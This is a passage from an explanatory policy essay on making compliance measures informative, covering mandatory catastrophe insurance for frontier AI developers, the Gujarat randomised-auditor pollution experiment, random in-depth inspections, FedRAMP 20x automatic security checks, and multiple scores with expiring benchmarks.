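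| Insurance, same premium for every company | $100 million | $150 million | No |

The bottom row is an example of moral hazard, in which insurance gives people less reason to be careful. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when insurers reduce harm despite moral hazard. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the insurer behind the certification scheme with the AICPA, but the company did not fund the research.

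Trout argues that insurance can make companies more careful only if something is making them less careful than they should be, such as limited assets, a race for market share or overconfident founders. Insurance adds much less for small risks and for products that harm their own buyers, because customers already punish those companies. It adds the most for catastrophes that strike people who never bought the product.

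Insurers can help correct the problem by charging risky clients more, leaving part of each loss with the client, inspecting, refusing cover to companies that don't follow good practice, and paying for safety research. But Trout also describes some insurers that underpriced risk to win customers, and others that encouraged clients to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. Insurers like these would add to the demand for compliance documents.

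Trout thinks insurance has real potential in frontier AI but doesn't expect the market to realise it alone. In Trout's example, a developer with an expected loss of $10 million has no reason to pay $100 million for full cover. Trout therefore proposes a narrow legal mandate requiring a few leading developers to insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. A single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, would cover them. With no rivals, it would have little reason to underprice. Developers that shared each other's losses would also have a reason to inspect each other. The mandate would bar "pure captives", insurers owned by the company they insure, because a developer using one would be paying premiums to itself.

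One objection is that nobody knows what to charge for this insurance. For the two developers with yearly risks of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20, fair premiums for $100 billion of cover would be $100 million and $5 billion, but five years without an incident would barely help an insurer tell them apart. Trout discusses this objection and examines how insurers have priced nuclear accidents, terrorism, pandemics and cyberattacks. Until an AI insurer has losses to learn from, it would have to base premiums on audits, safeguards and staff, which are inputs. But unlike most regulators and customers, it would lose its own money if it accepted worthless inputs.

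## Designing a compliance measure that still carries information

Regulators who have no catastrophes to count will keep relying on inputs such as audits. They need to design these measures so that a better score usually means a safer company. The strongest evidence on how to do this comes from factories in western India.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its dirtier factories to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The written rules were strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no audit firm could serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a factory that filed no audit risked losing its water and electricity. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor, as software companies do for security reports. The average fee was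 about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), less than it cost to take and analyse the samples.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment run with the regulator and covering 473 factories. The researchers chose about half by lot for a new system and assigned each of these an auditor at random. A central fund paid every auditor 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

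Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also re-measured pollution at factories under the old system, without warning the auditors.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors reported as within the legal limit | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit when the colleges re-measured | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

Auditors under the old system reported that 93% of factories were within the limit for fine particles in smoke, while the colleges found that 41% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. (These shares come from adding up the paper's regression estimates.)

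About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new system. The dirtiest factories accounted for the whole reduction, probably because they had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases just above it. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. A regulator tracking the compliance rate in the auditors' reports would have seen a rate 18 percentage points lower under the new system, even though pollution fell.

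The size of the pollution effect is uncertain. A few old-system factories had extremely high readings, and capping the top 0.5% of readings reduces the estimate from 0.21 to 0.14. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They can rule out that the new system merely attracted better auditors, because audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one. They tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300. In 2015 the regulator issued guidelines requiring random assignment of auditors, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

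Illinois could copy much of this for its audits of frontier developers, paying auditors from a levy on the developers. But an auditor of a frontier developer has more to learn than one who samples waste water. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where learning a client's business is expensive, though these give auditor and client more time to become friendly. Random assignment also needs a pool of competent auditors, and it means auditors are no longer rewarded for a good reputation. The politics may be harder still. When the US Congress reformed corporate auditing in 2002, it left out compulsory rotation of auditors, even though three former heads of the securities regulator backed it.

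### Checking a few in depth

Suppose a regulator has 100 working days to check 100 developers. It can spend one day on each, confirming that the developer has a test report, or spend five days on each of 20 developers chosen at random, examining the tests themselves. If every developer has a report, the first method gives a compliance rate of 100%. If the second method finds that eight of the 20 developers ran perfunctory tests, the regulator can be 95% confident that between about 22% and 61% of all 100 developers did. That range is wide, but even its low end would mean that more than a fifth of developers ran perfunctory tests.

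The choice must be random, which New York City's choice of 32 employers with published hiring audits was not.

Random checks also deter perfunctory testing, but only if the penalty is large enough. A developer that saves $200,000 by buying such a test and has a one in five chance of being inspected breaks even at a penalty of $1 million, the maximum for a first violation of New York's frontier AI law. With a one in 20 chance, the break-even penalty would be $4 million.

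Tentative evidence from Gujarat suggests that checking some of an auditor's reports makes their other reports more honest. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently re-measured also became more accurate at factories still under the old system.

This method works poorly when there are only a handful of companies, as with frontier developers. A regulator could instead sample within each company, for example by choosing ten of a framework's promises at random and examining those closely. This requires access to internal records that few auditors have now. A company may also gamble on not being caught, and the sample will usually miss a single dangerous failure among hundreds of sound practices.

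### Publishing who is missing

Between 26% and 36% of the factories in each half of the Gujarat experiment filed no audit in a given year, despite the threat of closure. Some claimed that the rule didn't cover them. The new system did not reliably increase the number of audits filed. Duflo and colleagues found a smaller effect on pollution among the factories that did file, which suggests that the dirtiest factories tended not to file under the old system. A compliance rate calculated from the filed reports would have excluded those factories.

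New York's hiring law has the same gap, which the city could narrow by requiring every employer that uses hiring software to post either an audit or a sentence explaining why it needs none. Suppose that of 400 such employers, 20 post audits, 230 claim an exemption and 150 post nothing. The compliance rate is 12% if all the exemptions are valid and 5% if none is. Publishing the three counts would show how much the rate depends on the exemptions, and inspectors could check a sample of the claims.

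The burden falls on employers the law was never meant to regulate, and a lawyer can produce exemption statements in bulk. If a regulator started reporting the share of employers with *either* document, that figure could be inflated too.

### Automatic checks in place of descriptions: FedRAMP 20x

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) vets the security of cloud services for US government agencies. For about 15 years, providers assembled packages of hundreds or thousands of pages, hired an assessor and found an agency to sponsor them, according to FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026). FedRAMP 20x, launched in March 2025, drops the sponsor and replaces most of the written descriptions with key security indicators. The provider supplies measurements for each indicator, preferably from automatic, repeated checks. For example, instead of writing that it requires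 two-step login, a provider could report an automatic count of the accounts that currently lack it.

Adoption is at an early stage. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports that FedRAMP received 26 complete packages in the first pilot and had time to review only 13. A second pilot, at a higher security level, ended in March 2026 with 14 qualifying submissions (FedRAMP, 2026). In May most agencies had not yet looked at a 20x package. FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services* reports that the final rules came out in June and become mandatory on 1 January 2027, although the old route stays open until 11 June.

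By early November 2026, 26 companies had limited pilot certificates, according to MeriTalk's *Perplexity Earns First Full FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification*. Only one product, from the AI company Perplexity, had a full certificate at Class C, the level for most ordinary business services. FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam* reports that seven had the new entry-level Class A certificate and nearly 100 were in the queue. The highest level, Class D, has no certificates yet.

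Continuous checks mainly help by keeping the evidence current, because they can show a safeguard failing between annual assessments. Months of consistent machine records are also harder to invent than a paragraph of text. According to Bright Defense's *FedRAMP 20x Reshapes Federal Cloud Certification*, a vendor's summary, Class C applicants need at least two automatic methods per indicator and six months of past results.

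However, providers largely design their own checks, so a check can pass because it covers too little. If software confirms that all 950 servers on a company's inventory have the latest security updates, but the company has left another 50 off the list, the indicator reads 100% when the true figure may be as low as 95%. Assessors in the second pilot were unsure how deeply and how widely to test. FedRAMP found that reviews went faster when the assessor had read the code behind the checks. Reading the code is also the obvious way to catch a check that covers too little.

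FedRAMP describes the indicators as outcome metrics, but counting accounts with two-step login measures safeguards. The outcome that matters is fewer breaches, and nobody seems to have compared breaches at providers on the old and new routes. The pilots can't show whether the new route reduces breaches, because the first three companies in the second pilot had all passed the first one, and each received five or six hours of help from FedRAMP's leaders.

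Entry-level certification also still depends on the documents it was supposed to move away from. FedRAMP's rules (2026) let a provider support a Class A application with a SOC 2 Type II report, though the provider must also address the security indicators. A perfunctory report would count as much as an honest one unless FedRAMP examines the auditor's work.

The program's public catalogue has improved in some respects. Since July it has marked services that are fixing known problems, and since October it has shown pilot certificates separately from full ones, according to FedRAMP's change log (2026). The July update also removed figures on how often agencies reuse a certificate. FedRAMP says agencies already use the pilot products widely but concedes it lacks the data to show this.

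### Grading quality

Unlike a count of audits, a grade can distinguish a thorough audit from a cursory one. But readers have to know what the grade measures. Many people who commented on FedRAMP's plans assumed that a higher level meant the government had accepted the risk of using the service. According to Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Compliance 2026*, FedRAMP replied that the levels describe how much information a provider has supplied, not how secure its system is.

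Gujarat could grade auditors fairly because it could compare their readings with the colleges'. But its formula averaged the differences across pollutants, so an auditor who reported too little water pollution and too much air pollution could apparently still earn a good score. The pay bands were also relative, so half of the auditors would have earned the top rate even if all of them had audited poorly.

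A regulator can check a water test by testing a second sample, but AI evaluations have no equivalent check. A regulator could create one by giving evaluators a model with a known hidden flaw and recording who finds it, much as planted errors are used to test human reviewers. Such models would be expensive to build, and evaluators might get better at finding planted flaws without getting better at finding real ones. Without such a check, however, a grade is one expert's opinion, which a company can dispute and a lenient grader can inflate.

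### Pairing an input with a result

A regulator that publishes an input count can publish a measure of performance beside it. FedRAMP does something like this with the security inboxes that its providers must maintain for urgent messages. Having an inbox is an input, but FedRAMP also tests the inboxes every quarter and publishes the results. Unlike the Gujarat colleges, which gave no notice, FedRAMP usually announces its tests, so a provider may watch its inbox more closely than it otherwise would.

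| Input count | Paired measure | How the paired measure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Staff trained against phishing | Clicks on a fixed set of fake emails | Staff warn each other about familiar emails |
| Decisions reviewed by a person | Share of planted errors caught | Planted errors may be too easy |
| Providers with a security inbox | Replies to a test message | Providers prepare for an announced test |
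| AI models tested before release | Serious failures after release | Poor monitoring lowers the count |

If the input count rises for two years while the outcome measure paired with it stays flat, the regulator has reason to investigate. It doesn't yet have proof that the input is useless, since conditions may have become more dangerous. No useful paired measure exists for the rarest disasters.

The AI row of the table is the hardest to fill. The March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, as described in Issues in Science and Technology, found that best practices, tested methods and even shared terms for monitoring AI after release are still at an early stage. The report, which drew on experts in government, industry and universities, divides monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts.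 A developer could therefore have a perfect compliance record while its users increasingly misunderstood its product, which is a human factors problem. Each category needs its own experts and methods, which makes full monitoring expensive.

### Several measures, and expiry dates

Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco propose replacing single scores with several measures that limit one another. For hiring software, they would track how well it identifies suitable candidates, whether it selects groups at equal rates, and whether it still works for applicants from other places or periods. If a company improved one measure at the expense of another, the loss would appear in the results.

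Every measure needs its own minimum, because a high average can hide a low score. A tool that scores 95, 95 and 50 averages 80, so it would pass a rule that required an average of 70 but fail one that required 70 on each measure. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) applies this idea to licences for AI systems, with five scores, a minimum for each and an expiry date on every certificate. Nobody has tested the proposal. Before scoring, it would check that the required documents are present, unaltered and consistent. Saparning expects this to prevent paper compliance, but a report of a perfunctory test could pass the check.

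Separate minimums also reject more good systems. If a sound system has a 95% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 77% chance of passing all five. Separate criteria also make it harder to set licence fees of the kind Singh and colleagues proposed.

Gasser and colleagues also want the benchmarks in every major evaluation framework to expire unless a periodic review renews them. They expect every benchmark to lose its value as developers adapt to it. OpenAI, for instance, disclosed that parts of several standard tests had been mixed into GPT-4's training data by mistake. Besides such contamination, warning signs are a sudden jump to near-perfect scores, top systems with nearly identical scores, and scores that rise while results in real use don't improve. Reviewers should ask why a benchmark failed before replacing it, because the speed of its decline shows how quickly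 developers adapt to oversight.

An expiry date forces a decision that officials would otherwise postpone. But replacing the test breaks the series of results, so a regulator can't tell whether models improved or the new test was easier without running both tests side by side for a while. Developers can also lobby for an easier test at each renewal. And checking whether scores still predict real failures requires post-release data, which the NIST report found scarce.

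### Phasing in by lot

The Gujarat researchers could measure the effect of their reform because they assigned it at random, as the Ontario researchers proposed to do for the surgical checklist. If a regulator can't inspect everyone in the first year, choosing at random whom to inspect first takes little extra effort and leaves a fair comparison group.

The comparison is informative only if it covers enough releases. In the earlier example, 15% of releases from the 60 developers who had not wanted an outside test fail seriously. If compulsory testing lowers this to 10%, a study needs about 680 releases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 30 developers in each group, that is about 23 releases per developer, and more if one company's failures tend to have the same cause. Drawing lots would therefore suit hospitals, employers or makers of small AI products. There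 are too few frontier developers for such a study, although a regulator could still draw lots among a single developer's models or internal teams to decide which ones get a deep audit first.

If the protection works, customers of the companies that wait go without it for longer. Effects can also spread between the groups. Gujarat's auditors became more honest at old-system factories once the colleges had checked their work, which would have made the two systems look more alike than they were.

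### Whether a complicated measure can be enforced

A developer needs to know before a release whether it is complying, and a court needs to be able to decide afterwards whether it did. Five scores with different minimums and benchmarks that expire make both judgments harder and give a well-funded company more to argue about. Gasser and colleagues accept that regulators want definite thresholds and the public wants clear judgments, but they think a single score gives false confidence.

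The objection is sound for penalties, but most of these designs leave the legal duty unchanged. Gujarat's limit for particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre both before and after the experiment, which changed only how auditors were chosen, paid and checked. Random inspections, published exemptions and phasing in by lottery are also compatible with a one-line rule. Multiple scores and expiring benchmarks fit less well, and a regulator might do better to use them to judge whether its rule works than to decide whom to fine.

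That division requires officials to collect data that could show their own rule is failing, and the simple compliance rate will always be easier to announce.
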